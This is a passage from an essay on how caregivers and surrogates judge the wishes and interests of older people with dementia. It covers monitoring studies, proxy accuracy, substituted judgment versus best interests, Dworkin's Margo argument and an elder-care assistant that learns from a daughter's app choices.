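Anna also has interests of her own. If the assistant watches Ruth closely, Anna worries less and makes fewer trips across town, but Ruth is the one being watched. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* gives this as a reason to expect disagreement, since monitoring has different risks and benefits for parents and children.

For *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed ten mothers who received home-delivered meals and, separately, one adult child of each. The researchers described three kinds of monitoring and asked both mother and child whether the mother should have them, now or in the future.

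| Technology | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and her child disagreed, the child was the one who wanted the technology. Ten families are too few to show how common such disagreement is, and the mothers were considering devices they had never used. But none of the children was less keen than their mother, as some should have been if they had simply been guessing badly.

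Some of the children knew that they were setting their mother's view aside. One said, "My mother would hate that, and I would love it." This child could have correctly predicted the mother's answer and still chosen the camera. Others seem to have misjudged their mother's view. Three children who were already considering a camera said that it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, while their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy. Wanting the camera may have made it harder for these children to see the objection, though three cases cannot establish that.

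The children also underestimated what their mothers could understand. All ten doubted that their mother would grasp what the devices did, but every mother then explained them correctly. The mothers had no signs of dementia, so a loss of capacity does not explain the children's doubts. Seven of the children thought it unimportant that their mother fully understand the devices, and nine were confident that they could talk her into accepting them.

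The mothers often objected because there were things they didn't want their children to know. One worried that she would be seen on camera taking food she wasn't supposed to have from the refrigerator. Several wanted to keep romantic relationships private. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, participants feared that children who knew too much would raise the subject of their parents leaving home. Ruth might have the same fear about the assistant's sensors, and she would be unlikely to tell Anna.

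Paid carers also have interests of their own. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* (van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and Wouters, 2025) reviewed 31 articles on nursing homes and found that nursing staff rated residents' safety above their experience of freedom, possibly because staff feared blame for accidents. The review provides less evidence of what residents think, because in 17 of the 20 articles that covered residents' views, other people had supplied those views in whole or in part.

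Some caregivers put the person's wishes ahead of safety or convenience. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* describes interviews with people without siblings who were considering monitoring for their parents. Many of them thought a parent's wishes should take priority over any other consideration, though some saw little need to restrict the family's access to even sensitive images.

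The two groups' broader priorities also overlap. Patel, Masoud and colleagues (2021), in *Engaging multi-stakeholder perspectives to identify dementia care research priorities*, asked 23 people with dementia and 101 family caregivers to rate 46 research topics. People with dementia gave their highest rating to help with continuing to live at home, which 91% of them and 72% of caregivers rated very important. The caregivers' two highest-rated topics were activities that might slow mental decline and ways to manage behaviour without medication. But few differences between the groups were statistically significant. Their interests probably conflict most over particular devices and routines, such as those Anna's app asks about.

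### Feelings, values and everyday preferences

Anna can see whether Ruth has finished her tea, but she has to infer whether Ruth enjoyed the company. Proxy reports are generally affected by how observable a matter is, according to Dagne and colleagues. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* notes that care workers hesitated to judge whether a person felt safe, as opposed to whether the person was safe. In a hospice study described in *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, healthcare workers answering for patients found a questionnaire about health functioning easier than ones about wider wellbeing, and made fewer errors on it.

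Caregivers can err in either direction about how a person feels. According to one psychological theory, the hot-cold empathy gap, people who are not in pain underestimate how intense another person's pain is. But proxies commonly rate overall wellbeing lower than the person does. One reason may be that relatives tend to compare a person with how she used to be, while care staff compare her with other residents. Anna remembers her mother running a household, so an afternoon that Ruth finds pleasant may look to Anna like a loss. Kinchin adds that the gap between people's ratings and proxies' own views tends to widen as cognitive impairment progresses.

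Values are even harder to observe, and they matter more for an assistant than preferences about resuscitation do. A review by Clayton and colleagues describes a 2009 study by Whitlatch and others, in which 267 people with cognitive impairment rated the importance of 24 values and preferences in their lives and care, and their caregivers predicted the ratings. The caregivers generally knew which values were important, but they significantly underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24. The review reports this as 33% accuracy, apparently because the average ratings did not differ significantly for the other eight. Since this figure compares group averages, it does not mean that caregivers were right about only a third of individuals.

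Later studies found the same tendency. In Reamy's 2011 study of 266 pairs, caregivers underestimated how important all five values covered were to the person with dementia: autonomy, family, control, safety and not being a burden. In Miller's 2019 study of 228 pairs, three quarters of caregivers broadly understood the person's values, and a quarter underestimated their importance. The items that caregivers underestimated included who helps with care, not being a burden and taking part in social activities.

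Underrating everything equally would do less harm in Anna's app than in a questionnaire, because each tap compares two behaviours. If Anna halved the importance of both safety and independence, she would still pick the same behaviour as Ruth. Her choices differ from Ruth's when she underrates one more than the other, and some research suggests that caregivers do this. According to work cited by Berridge and Wetle, relatives who become surrogates are likely to give less weight than older adults do to autonomy and relationships, and more to physical health and safety. Reamy's finding that caregivers also underestimate the importance of safety is compatible with this if they underestimate autonomy by more.

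There is less evidence on how accurately caregivers answer questions about daily life. In Towsley's 2022 study of 36 nursing home residents, also in Clayton's review, researchers compared the care preferences residents had expressed on video with what relatives and staff thought the residents preferred. The two matched 43% of the time in the control group, and 58% and 66% in the two groups that received the study's intervention. The control figure is well below the 68% for surrogates' predictions about treatment, but the questions were different and the study was small.

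American nursing homes routinely record residents' preferences about care and activities, and ask relatives or staff when the resident does not answer. Block and Roberts (2025), in *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care*, examined 357,321 residents who had two such assessments in 2019. The person answering changed for 40,799 of them. In about 46% of those cases a relative or staff member took over from the resident, and in about 34% the resident took over from a relative or staff member. Dementia was only slightly more common among residents whose family took over from them (50.0%) than among those who took over from their family (46.5%). The study did not test whether the answers were accurate, but it shows that a person who needs someone else to answer at one assessment may be able to answer for themselves later the same year.

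### Errors that lean and errors that scatter

Some of these errors are random and cancel out over many answers. Others are systematic, meaning that they go in the same direction each time, so collecting more answers does not remove them. Caution and the caregiver's own stake both produce systematic errors, towards treatment in the studies of couples and towards monitoring in the study of mothers and children. When caregivers answer the wish question, their answers shift towards what they think is good for the person, which in the Norwegian interviews was wellbeing and safety.

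Because caregivers cannot see everything the person experiences, their answers differ from hers both systematically and randomly. They consistently rate her wellbeing, and how much her values matter to her, lower than she does. When caregivers try to answer as the person would, the average gap halves, but their answers still agree poorly with those of individual people. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably random, caused by misread moods and by good and bad days.

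Projection can look like random error across the families in a study and still be systematic in Ruth's home. In the ranking study, the average error on any one statement was at most 0.66 on the nine-point scale, because some families' overestimates offset others' underestimates. Ruth's assistant learns from only one family, so no other family's errors offset Anna's. If Anna dislikes being alone and assumes that her mother does too, she will tap for company every evening. More taps would average out her slips and passing misreadings, but not this assumption.

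## Substituted judgment and best interests

If Anna taps for company every evening and her mother, Ruth, would rather be alone, Anna is wrong only if her task was to choose as Ruth would. If her task was to choose what is good for Ruth, she may well be right. Medical ethics and law have a standard for each task.

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made in the circumstances if she had capacity. Under best interests, the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces substituted judgment to respect for autonomy (a person's claim to direct her own life) and best interests to beneficence (the duty to do people good).

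According to *Prediction of life-story narrative*, the study in which relatives ranked 47 statements about the end of life, a surrogate making a substituted judgment must set aside what she would want for herself or for someone she loves, what she thinks is best for the patient, and what most people would choose. A daughter who answers the question "What do you want for your mother?" is therefore not making a substituted judgment, however well she knows her mother.

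Such decisions come up often. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* estimates that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when an important medical decision is due. The usual rule puts the standards in an order, which *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare*, an article on the care of prisoners, describes as widely accepted:

1. If the patient left instructions that cover the situation, follow them.
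2. If she did not, use what is known of her past decisions and values to make the choice she would have made.
3. If too little is known about her, or she never had capacity, do what is best for her.

Ranking substituted judgment above best interests copies the way doctors treat people who have capacity. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would plainly help her, and the surgeon has to accept that. Under this ranking, if she loses capacity, the surgeon gives the same priority to the refusal she would have made.

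### How the law defines the standards

Substituted judgment began as a rule about spending the money of adults without capacity. In the early nineteenth century, English courts could spend such an adult's property only for that adult's own benefit. As Phillips and Wendler recount in *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014), this kept judges from helping needy relatives even when the owner would clearly have wanted to help. Starting with *Ex parte Whitbread*, judges allowed gifts to relatives by asking what the owner would have wanted. The doctrine therefore comes from cases where the owner's likely choice conflicted with the owner's own benefit.

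Substituted judgment reached medicine through cases such as that of Karen Ann Quinlan, who stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods in April 1975, aged 21, and never regained awareness. Her father asked for authority to have her respirator disconnected. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court had no doubt that she could decide to stop the respirator if she were briefly lucid and understood her condition. But it found that her remembered conversations with friends were too weak as evidence of what she would choose. The court still let her guardian and family give their "best judgment" of her choice, on condition that her doctors and a hospital ethics committee saw no reasonable possibility of her regaining awareness. It added that the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same way for themselves. The ruling therefore relied more on trust in her family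 and a belief about what nearly everyone wants than on knowledge of Karen herself.

A year later, in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court worded the standard much as it is worded today. The decision should be the one the patient would make if competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". The surrogate should therefore imagine a patient who can reason about her situation but is otherwise in the same situation. If the surrogate instead imagined the patient without the stroke that took her capacity, that patient would have no reason to accept stroke treatment. Massachusetts judges still handle requests for substituted judgment orders. In the same court's *Guardianship of M.Z*, for example, a hospital wanted authority to give a patient antipsychotic drugs.

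A car accident in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state, with reflexes but no sign of significant mental function, and her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her by tube. At 25 she had told a housemate that, if sick or injured, she would not want to live unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". Missouri's highest court found this remark too unreliable to establish her wishes. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), a U.S. Supreme Court majority held that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of the patient's own wishes before such treatment is withdrawn, and need not accept the judgment of close relatives instead. It held this partly because a mistaken decision to stop treatment, unlike one to continue it, cannot be corrected later.

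The ruling left states free to decide how much evidence a surrogate needs and what happens when she has less, but it did not change what substituted judgment means. *Life and Death Choices after Cruzan* objects that ordinary people state their views in just such simple remarks to those close to them, and that most want family or trusted friends to decide, not the state. Other courts have asked for less proof. *An Ethical Façade?* describes the case of Earle Spring, in which a court used substituted judgment even though he had never clearly said whether he wanted treatment. His family believed he would have stopped it.

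English law makes the person's wishes part of her best interests, so it does not rank the two standards. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* leaves "best interests" undefined because, according to its official notes, it has to cover such a wide range of decisions. Section 4 instead lists what the decision-maker must consider, including the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had capacity, and any other factors she would probably consider. In *Aintree v James*, Lady Hale told decision-makers to put themselves in the patient's place and ask what his attitude to the treatment would be. *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?*, which quotes her, calls the choice between the two standards a false dichotomy. But an English decision-maker must consider the person's wishes and need not follow them, so he can be sure that a patient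 would refuse treatment and still conclude, after weighing everything, that it is in her best interests.

The United Nations committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects best-interests decisions for adults. In its 2014 general comment, it asks others to make significant efforts to find out what the person wants. If that proves impracticable, they must use the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of judging her best interests. This is close to substituted judgment, but it involves interpreting the person as she is, including her current gestures and reactions, rather than imagining her with capacity. It can therefore also apply to people who have never met a legal test of capacity.

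### The argument for substituted judgment

The case for substituted judgment rests on three premises:

1. A person's autonomy still makes a claim on others after she has lost capacity.
2. Others respect that claim by making the choice she would have made.
3. Surrogates can tell, well enough, what that choice is.

Putting substituted judgment before best interests, the usual order, also requires assuming that respect for autonomy outranks concern for a person's welfare, as it normally does for people with capacity.

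### Does autonomy outlast capacity?

Phillips and Wendler argue that it would be strange if doctors had to defer to a patient with Alzheimer's disease until she lost the ability to decide, and could then ignore her preferences, interests and values. *An Ethical Façade?* quotes the ethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who think it unfair to take away a person's decision-making rights merely because she is no longer autonomous. Respecting patients' values after they lose capacity also benefits people who still have it, because they can expect others to act on their values later.

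The philosopher Daniel Brudney objects that respecting someone's self-determination means respecting the exercise of her will, and a patient who needs a surrogate is not exercising it. Phillips and Wendler accept this for one part of autonomy, which they call liberty, the freedom to make one's own decisions, good or bad, without interference. They imagine a man who arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car accident, having left no instructions. The staff could leave him on a trolley in the corridor without interfering with any decision of his, but nobody would say this respected him. Phillips and Wendler think another part of autonomy survives, which is having one's life go according to one's own values. Others can still bring this about when the person can't.

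That seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the one the argument started with. A competent patient's refusal is binding even if it is foolish or contradicts her own values, because the decision is hers. Once she can no longer decide, that reason no longer applies, though there is still a reason to let her values shape her care. Brudney therefore thinks that concern for a patient's welfare, or even for her family, can sometimes outweigh what she would choose. Phillips and Wendler disagree about how easily this can happen, but the priority of autonomy over welfare for competent people does not settle the matter for people who cannot decide for themselves.

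### Is the would-be choice the right one to follow?

Doctors do not treat a competent patient according to a decision she would have made but never did. Some critics conclude that hypothetical choices have nothing to do with self-determination. The natural reply is that they matter as evidence of a patient's values, since people mostly choose what fits their values. If so, a hypothetical choice should not count when it is poor evidence of those values.

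Phillips and Wendler illustrate this with a patient who always refused injections and now lacks capacity and needs antibiotics through a drip. If she could choose, she would refuse. If her reason was a religious belief that needles violate something sacred, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse too. But if she was simply terrified of needles, thought the fear baseless and regretted that she could never overcome it, refusing on her behalf would leave her subject to a fear she wanted to be rid of. Similarly, they argue that if a patient habitually misjudged probabilities, a surrogate shows him no respect by deliberately repeating his errors.

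In many other cases, a person's values don't favour any one option, so a prediction can't be faithful to them. Someone choosing among five favourite restaurants, or deciding which socks to wear, usually just picks one. While she has capacity, others should leave the choice to her because it is hers. Once she can't choose, Phillips and Wendler see no value for her in guessing which socks she would have picked. Much of what Ruth's assistant does probably involves choices of this kind.

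In *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, Sim and Wrigley (2026) identify a related gap between wanting something and agreeing to it. A woman may hope that scientists find a cure for her disease, and even want to help, but be unwilling to spend every Tuesday in a hospital, so a surrogate who knows what she wanted still has to guess what she would have agreed to.

### Can surrogates know what the patient would choose?

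Critics point out that surrogates are right only about two thirds of the time, and argue that substituted judgment amounts to guesswork.

Substituted judgment can be the right standard even if surrogates often mispredict what the patient would want. Whether they should use it in practice depends on how well they would do with another standard. A surrogate told to do what is best for the patient might match the patient's wishes even less often, and would also need to know a good deal about the patient to judge what is best. Surrogates' errors count more strongly against treating a relative's prediction as the patient's own decision than against the standard itself.

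Substituted judgment may not even have a right answer. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* notes that people who have not recorded their treatment preferences in a directive are more likely to change those preferences. They are also the people who most need a substituted judgment.

Sim and Wrigley explain why there may be no answer to what a patient would have chosen, even if her preferences were stable. On a standard account, a statement about what someone would have done is true if she does it in the closest possible world, meaning an imagined situation that matches the real one except that she can decide. Several such situations may be equally close. She might hear the options from a doctor she has known for years, or from a stranger at three in the morning. If she would consent in the first situation and refuse in the second, no fact about her determines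 which answer is her substituted judgment. They expect this problem to arise more often with decisions about joining medical research, which few people discuss in advance, than with decisions about treatment.

In some cases, the surrogate knows what the patient wanted. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (Braun, Naik and McCullough, 2009) describes a Mr H, who lived for seven years with a disease that slowly paralysed him. He said many times that he did not want a ventilator, and confirmed it when his breathing began to fail. After he became delirious, his wife told the doctor what he had said. She did not have to imagine what he would want. Braun and colleagues call what she did a report, and think it misleading to say that she made a decision at all.

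Their other example is Mrs F, who had advanced lung cancer and had never talked with her husband about medical care. After ten days on a ventilator she was no better, and the doctors asked him to choose between comfort care and a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe for longer-term ventilation. He asked them to do everything while he came to terms with her death. Mr F did have to decide, and very little he knew could help him work out what she would have chosen.

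The usual order allows for this difference, since a surrogate who knows too little to predict the person's choice moves on to best interests. But it doesn't clearly specify when she should stop trying to predict. Her own confidence is an unreliable test, because in studies of surrogates' accuracy, confident surrogates were often no more accurate than the rest.

### How much leeway patients want to give

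A patient may want her surrogate to make a different choice from the one she would make for herself. Phillips and Wendler mention a patient who would have turned off her own ventilator but would rather stay on it than make her daughter live with the guilt of turning it off. Even if the daughter predicted perfectly what her mother would choose for herself, acting on that prediction would go against what her mother wanted her to do.

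Many patients seem to want to give their relatives this kind of freedom. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports on dying cancer patients in China who received different versions of an advance directive. Among those whose form had comfort care as the default, 30.2% thought that the relative deciding for them must follow the directive, compared with 6% of those whose default was life extension. The gap suggests that people do not hold these views firmly, or that they insist more on some instructions than on others. Families often have a larger say in medical decisions in China than in Western countries, so the percentages may not apply in the West. But according to Sim and Wrigley, several studies have also found people willing to let a surrogate depart somewhat from their stated preferences about taking part in research.

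Many people also care who decides. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, asked 618 people online and 50 people recruited in retirement homes to imagine either being incapacitated or deciding for an incapacitated relative, and then to rank six ways of making the decision. Participants in both roles ranked a surrogate chosen by the patient first, a family discussion aimed at consensus second and a family vote third, above a relative assigned by law, the doctor and a statistical rule. The online participants were about 35 on average and had probably thought little about the matter. Among the older participants, the differences between several options were too small to be reliable.

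A defender of substituted judgment can reply that leeway is itself something the patient may want. If the patient would have said "let my daughter decide", the daughter respects that wish by using her own judgment. This is a fair reply, but the standard then determines only who chooses the treatment, not which treatment she should choose. Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether it matters more which decision is made or who makes it. For an individual patient, the simplest solution is to ask her while she can still answer, especially since some patients clearly want their instructions followed exactly.

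### People who never had capacity

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 when doctors found he had leukaemia. He had a profound intellectual disability, with a mental age of under three, and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He communicated by gestures and grunts, and staff could not get an intelligible answer even when they asked if he was in pain. A court found only two relatives, his sisters, who preferred not to be involved.

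Chemotherapy offered Saikewicz a 30% to 40% chance of remission, probably lasting two to thirteen months. It would also cause nausea and other side effects, and he might have to be held down for hours during the infusions. Without it, he would probably die within weeks or months, without much pain. A judge ordered that chemotherapy be withheld, and Saikewicz died that September. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the order on the ground that he would have made the same decision himself.

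The court reached this conclusion even though most people with leukaemia choose chemotherapy. It argued that their choice is little evidence of what he would have chosen. Other patients know why they are suffering, and hope makes it bearable, whereas he would have felt only pain and fear. The relevant question was whether most people would accept treatment if they knew only that something strange and painful would happen to them, in unfamiliar surroundings, for reasons they could never understand.

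This is a perceptive way to think about what chemotherapy would have been like for him, but it is hard to see how it reveals a choice. If Joseph Saikewicz had been able to weigh a 35% chance of remission, he would have had a different mind and a different life, and nothing about the real man determines what that other person would value. The court's reasons (his pain, his fear, the small chance of benefit) all concern the effects of treatment on him. The guardian whom the probate judge appointed for the case had given much the same reasons for concluding that it was in his best interests not to be treated. A Kentucky court had reasoned similarly in 1969, when it allowed surgeons to take a kidney from a donor who lacked capacity. It judged that the transplant would benefit both donor and recipient, and presumed from this that the donor would have agreed.

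The Massachusetts court took its approach for moral reasons. It did not want Saikewicz to lose the right to refuse treatment because he could not exercise it, and it thought that always imposing treatment that other people may decline would treat him as less worthy than they are. One can agree with that and still say openly that someone else judged chemotherapy to be bad for him. Critics could then dispute the weight given to his fear, which is much easier than disputing what an imaginary Saikewicz would have said.

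The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes less sharply between substituted judgment and best interests. Someone who has never been able to make a complicated medical decision may still have what it calls the starting points of one, such as people she loves or a passion for painting or dancing. Suppose two treatments work equally well, but one would leave her hands unsteady. A surrogate who knows that painting is the centre of her life can choose the other for that reason. This highly personal reasoning looks much like substituted judgment, but it serves her interests and does not reconstruct an autonomous choice, so the surrogate need not treat everything she values as decisive. If one attachment would destroy everything else she cares about and she can't see that, the surrogate should protect the rest. The entry relies on general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain only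 for infants and people with the most severe brain damage, who lack even these starting points.

### Values instead of predicted choices

Three proposals are meant to keep the appeal of substituted judgment without asking surrogates to predict what the person would choose. Phillips and Wendler defend one and compare it with the other two.

| Approach | What the surrogate tries to do | Role of an advance directive | When the family's interests count |
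|---|---|---|---|
| Usual substituted judgment | Make the choice the patient would make | Comes first | They don't |
| Authentic life (Brudney) | Continue the life the patient led | Comes first | They can sometimes outweigh authenticity |
| Substituted interests (Sulmasy and Snyder) | Serve the patient's interests in the light of her values | Evidence of her interests | When serving them is good for the patient |
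| Endorsed life (Phillips and Wendler) | Promote the life the patient valued | Comes first | As far as the patient cared about them |

Brudney wants a patient's care to fit the particular person she has been. Phillips and Wendler test this on a man who loves his family but becomes angry under stress, makes medical decisions without regard to them, and always apologises afterwards. Continuing the life he led would mean ignoring his family's interests again, while promoting the life he valued would mean considering them, as he wished he had. The example supports following the life a patient valued rather than how he behaved, though it may be unfair to Brudney. As Sim and Wrigley present his view, an authentic life draws on a person's past beliefs and values, which surely include the man's regret.

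In Sulmasy and Snyder's proposal, the surrogate describes the patient's values, relationships and known wishes, the doctor describes her condition and prospects, and together they work out what would be good for her as an individual. The proposal drops the appeal to an autonomy she can no longer exercise. Phillips and Wendler read it as replacing the whole three-step order. Sim and Wrigley think it keeps the order and changes only how the last step, best interests, works.

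All of these accounts deal well with the patient who regretted her fear of needles, and none requires a single correct answer about which socks to choose. They also rely on knowledge that relatives are more likely to have. Mr F had never talked with his wife about ventilators, but he presumably knew whether she fought setbacks or accepted them calmly. Phillips and Wendler cite a study suggesting that surrogates already see their task as honouring the patient's values.

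Appealing to a patient's deeper values leaves more room for interpretation. "She valued her independence" can support leaving Ruth alone or installing sensors that keep her out of a care home. Caregivers of people with dementia also tend to underrate how much the person's values matter to her. And a surrogate who dislikes a refusal can always describe it as a fear that the patient would have wanted to overcome. This danger is small in Phillips and Wendler's examples, because the patient herself regretted what she did. It would be sensible to let a surrogate set aside a choice she confidently predicts only if there is evidence that the patient disowned such choices, because an appeal to deeper values is otherwise too easy to abuse.

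Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* describes the responses to a later article by Brudney, in which even commentators who shared his doubts were reluctant to give up substituted judgment. Sulmasy and Snyder accused its defenders of false accuracy and false certainty. Sim and Wrigley, who write about research, reject a single standard. Following the philosopher W. D. Ross, they would have the surrogate weigh several duties, including duties to the patient and to society, none of which always takes priority. That may suit research, where a participant often has little to gain medically and the best-interests standard gives little reason to enrol her. As a general rule for decisions about someone's daily life, it would let benefits to other people count against hers, which most of the legal safeguards are meant to prevent.

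### Best interests and theories of a person's good

The argument for the best-interests standard starts from the premise that others owe it to a person who cannot look after her own interests to do so for her. It then assumes that others can tell what is good for her without predicting what she would choose, and that the surrogate will choose what is good for her rather than what the surrogate prefers.

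Theories of wellbeing differ on what is good for a person. On an experience theory, what matters is how her life feels to her. On a desire theory, it is getting what she wants. On an objective theory, some things, such as friendship, understanding or using her abilities, are good for her even if she neither wants nor enjoys them.

The theories can disagree about the same patient. Sim and Wrigley discuss a trial of a drug that might improve thinking in people with dementia but, if it worked, might also make a patient starkly aware of how impaired she was. Under an experience theory, the drug would harm her if the distress outweighed the pleasure her clearer mind brought. Her better understanding could be a gain in itself under an objective theory, while under a desire theory its value would depend on whether she wanted to know. If a patient like Nancy Cruzan felt nothing at all, continuing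 to feed her would neither benefit nor harm her under an experience theory, so the theory would give her parents no guidance.

Courts and hospitals have mostly avoided the theoretical question by asking what a reasonable person would want and pointing to goods that few would dispute, such as comfort, freedom from pain, and the recovery or development of abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to how little was known about the patients in the cases where they applied the best-interests standard. The standard does not have to be so general. The encyclopedia argues that, on any reasonable theory, a large part of what is good for someone is succeeding in what she cares about.

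Sim and Wrigley point out that if a person's interests were simply her preferences, the best interests standard would become substituted judgment. It remains a separate standard only if comfort, safety or other goods can sometimes count against what she would prefer.

### Paternalism

This also makes critics uneasy, because overriding someone's choice for her own good is paternalism, and most people think it wrong to do this to a competent adult. Defenders can answer that when a surrogate relies on best interests, the person has often made no choice that could be overridden. This answer works for an infant and for Saikewicz, but less well for Ruth, who made decades of choices that Anna could override.

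English law only softens the charge of paternalism, since a decision-maker must consider the person's wishes but can still decide against them. The problem is smaller under the usual American order, in which substituted judgment comes before best interests. Paternalism is most troubling where there is good evidence of what the person would choose, and there the surrogate must already follow that evidence. Best interests applies mainly where the evidence is thin, and a critic has to explain what the surrogate should do instead in those cases.

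### The surrogate's own values

In practice, someone has to decide what "best" means. Two daughters could know Ruth equally well, agree on every fact about her evenings, and still disagree about whether company is better for her than peace and quiet. Each daughter would probably decide by her own idea of a good old age.

Surrogates can also project their own preferences onto patients when using substituted judgment, but researchers can detect this by comparing the surrogates' predictions with patients' own answers. Best-interests judgments can't be checked the same way, because a patient's opinion of what is good for her is important evidence but doesn't settle the question unless a desire theory is true. A surrogate who consistently mistakes their own tastes for the patient's good may therefore never find out.

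A surrogate who must ask what a reasonable person would want has less freedom, but this standard replaces her values with the majority's, which may suit an unusual patient no better. Another remedy is to involve more people. Sulmasy and Snyder propose that the surrogate and the doctor decide together, and the court in *In Re Quinlan* favoured ethics committees partly because they could screen out unworthy motives in a family or a doctor.

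Some surrogates under strain may not be judging the patient's interests at all. Braun and colleagues suggest that a request to "do everything", like Mr F's, can be a way of coping with the burden of deciding. They advise doctors to treat it as a call for help and to explain that stopping treatment is sometimes in the patient's best interests.

### Children

For young children, there is no serious alternative to the best-interests standard. A four-year-old has never had the capacity to make a medical decision, so there is no earlier competent choice to reconstruct. The UN disability convention makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration, even though its committee rejects the standard for adults.

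A surrogate applying the standard has to look further ahead for a child than is usually necessary for an adult. Developing her abilities is one of the general goods on the traditional list, and it can conflict with what she enjoys now. A child who hates speech therapy may be much better off at fifteen for having had it. Parents inevitably use their own values to decide many of the questions the standard leaves open, and most societies accept this within limits. But a child's own attachments matter too, and more so as she grows. If one treatment would end a seven-year-old's dancing and another would not, a surrogate who considered only survival and pain would overlook much of what is good for her.

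### A case where the standards disagree and one where they agree

Suppose Ruth can no longer weigh the risk of falling in the dark, and she seems equally content to go out alone or with someone. For forty years she walked by herself after supper. When she broke her wrist on one of these walks at 75, she told Anna she would rather fall again than have somebody trailing after her, and she never took it back.

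Under substituted judgment, Ruth may walk alone. The endorsed life account gives the same result, because she stood by her preference and there is no sign that she regretted it. Under the general form of best interests, someone goes with her, since she would get the same exercise and fresh air with less danger. The English Act would require Anna to take the remark about the wrist seriously, but she could still decide on a companion. If Ruth had instead apologised for her stubbornness every time she came home with a bruise, the endorsed life account would support sending a companion, while a literal prediction of her choice would still be that she walks alone.

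Suppose Ruth has a painful bladder infection that a short course of antibiotic tablets would almost certainly cure. She has taken antibiotics without complaint all her life and does not object to them now. She would choose the tablets, and they are good for her and fit her values. Anna would say yes under either standard, so this answer, unlike her answer about the walk, would not show which one she was using.

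## When earlier and present wishes conflict

Ruth never took back her remark about walking alone, so Anna did not have to choose between her mother's earlier and present wishes. With other wishes, she might have to. Dementia can change what a person enjoys, fears and cares about within a few years, while a daughter's picture of her mother is formed over decades. A caregiver may therefore report accurately what the person used to want but misreport what she wants now. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1980s about whether others should follow a person's earlier or present wishes. They have mostly discussed life-saving treatment, often using the example of one contented woman with dementia.

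### Margo and Dworkin's two arguments

As a medical student, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met a woman with Alzheimer's disease named Margo. In his account, retold in *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022), Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needed such treatment. He argued that her doctors should follow the directive, both out of respect for her autonomy and for her own good.

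The argument from autonomy first appeared in an earlier essay by Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. Applied to Margo, it has three premises:

1. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole lives by their own values.
2. Margo had the capacity to do this when she signed the directive, did not change her mind while she still had it, and has now lost it.
3. The woman who signed the directive and the woman who now paints are the same person.

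If all three are true, respecting Margo's autonomy means following the directive, even if she now wants to live.

A simpler alternative to the first premise is that we let people decide for themselves because they usually know best what is good for them. On that view, Margo's directive would carry little weight, since healthy people are poor judges of a condition they have never been in. Dworkin rejects this view because we also let people do what they think is bad for them. We let a smoker who wishes he didn't smoke go on smoking, and we let a patient give up treatment so that someone needier can have it.

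To defend the second premise, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, his doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But if the accident that made him need blood also deranged him, and he would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered his senses, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy. The man wants the blood in both cases, so the difference must be whether he is still competent to revoke his earlier decision. Future regret alone does not explain the difference, since Dworkin would give the blood to a competent man who was certain to regret it the next day.

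The argument from Margo's own good depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding boredom. Critical interests are interests in what a person thinks makes her life a good one, such as raising her children well or staying independent. The argument again has three premises:

1. Critical interests matter more than experiential ones, and events can serve or damage them without the person feeling anything.
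2. What a person's critical interests are depends partly on her own convictions about her life as a whole.
3. Margo can no longer form such convictions, so her earlier ones still define her critical interests.

It would follow that treatment makes Margo's life worse overall, although she enjoys every day of it.

Dworkin limits the first argument in two ways that matter for Anna. He holds that someone with mild dementia is still in charge of her life if her choices are reasonably stable and fit her earlier character. The earlier person's authority, which he calls precedent autonomy, also requires that she actually made a decision with the later circumstances in mind. A relative's inference from her habits is not enough, though it may help show what is good for her. Most of what Anna knows about her mother is this kind of inference.

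Dworkin also accepts that his conclusion is harsh. If a patient with serious dementia pleads for treatment that he once validly refused, his autonomy requires others to deny it. They may be unable to do that, or may have other good reasons to treat him, but treating him would still go against his autonomy.

### Dresser's reply

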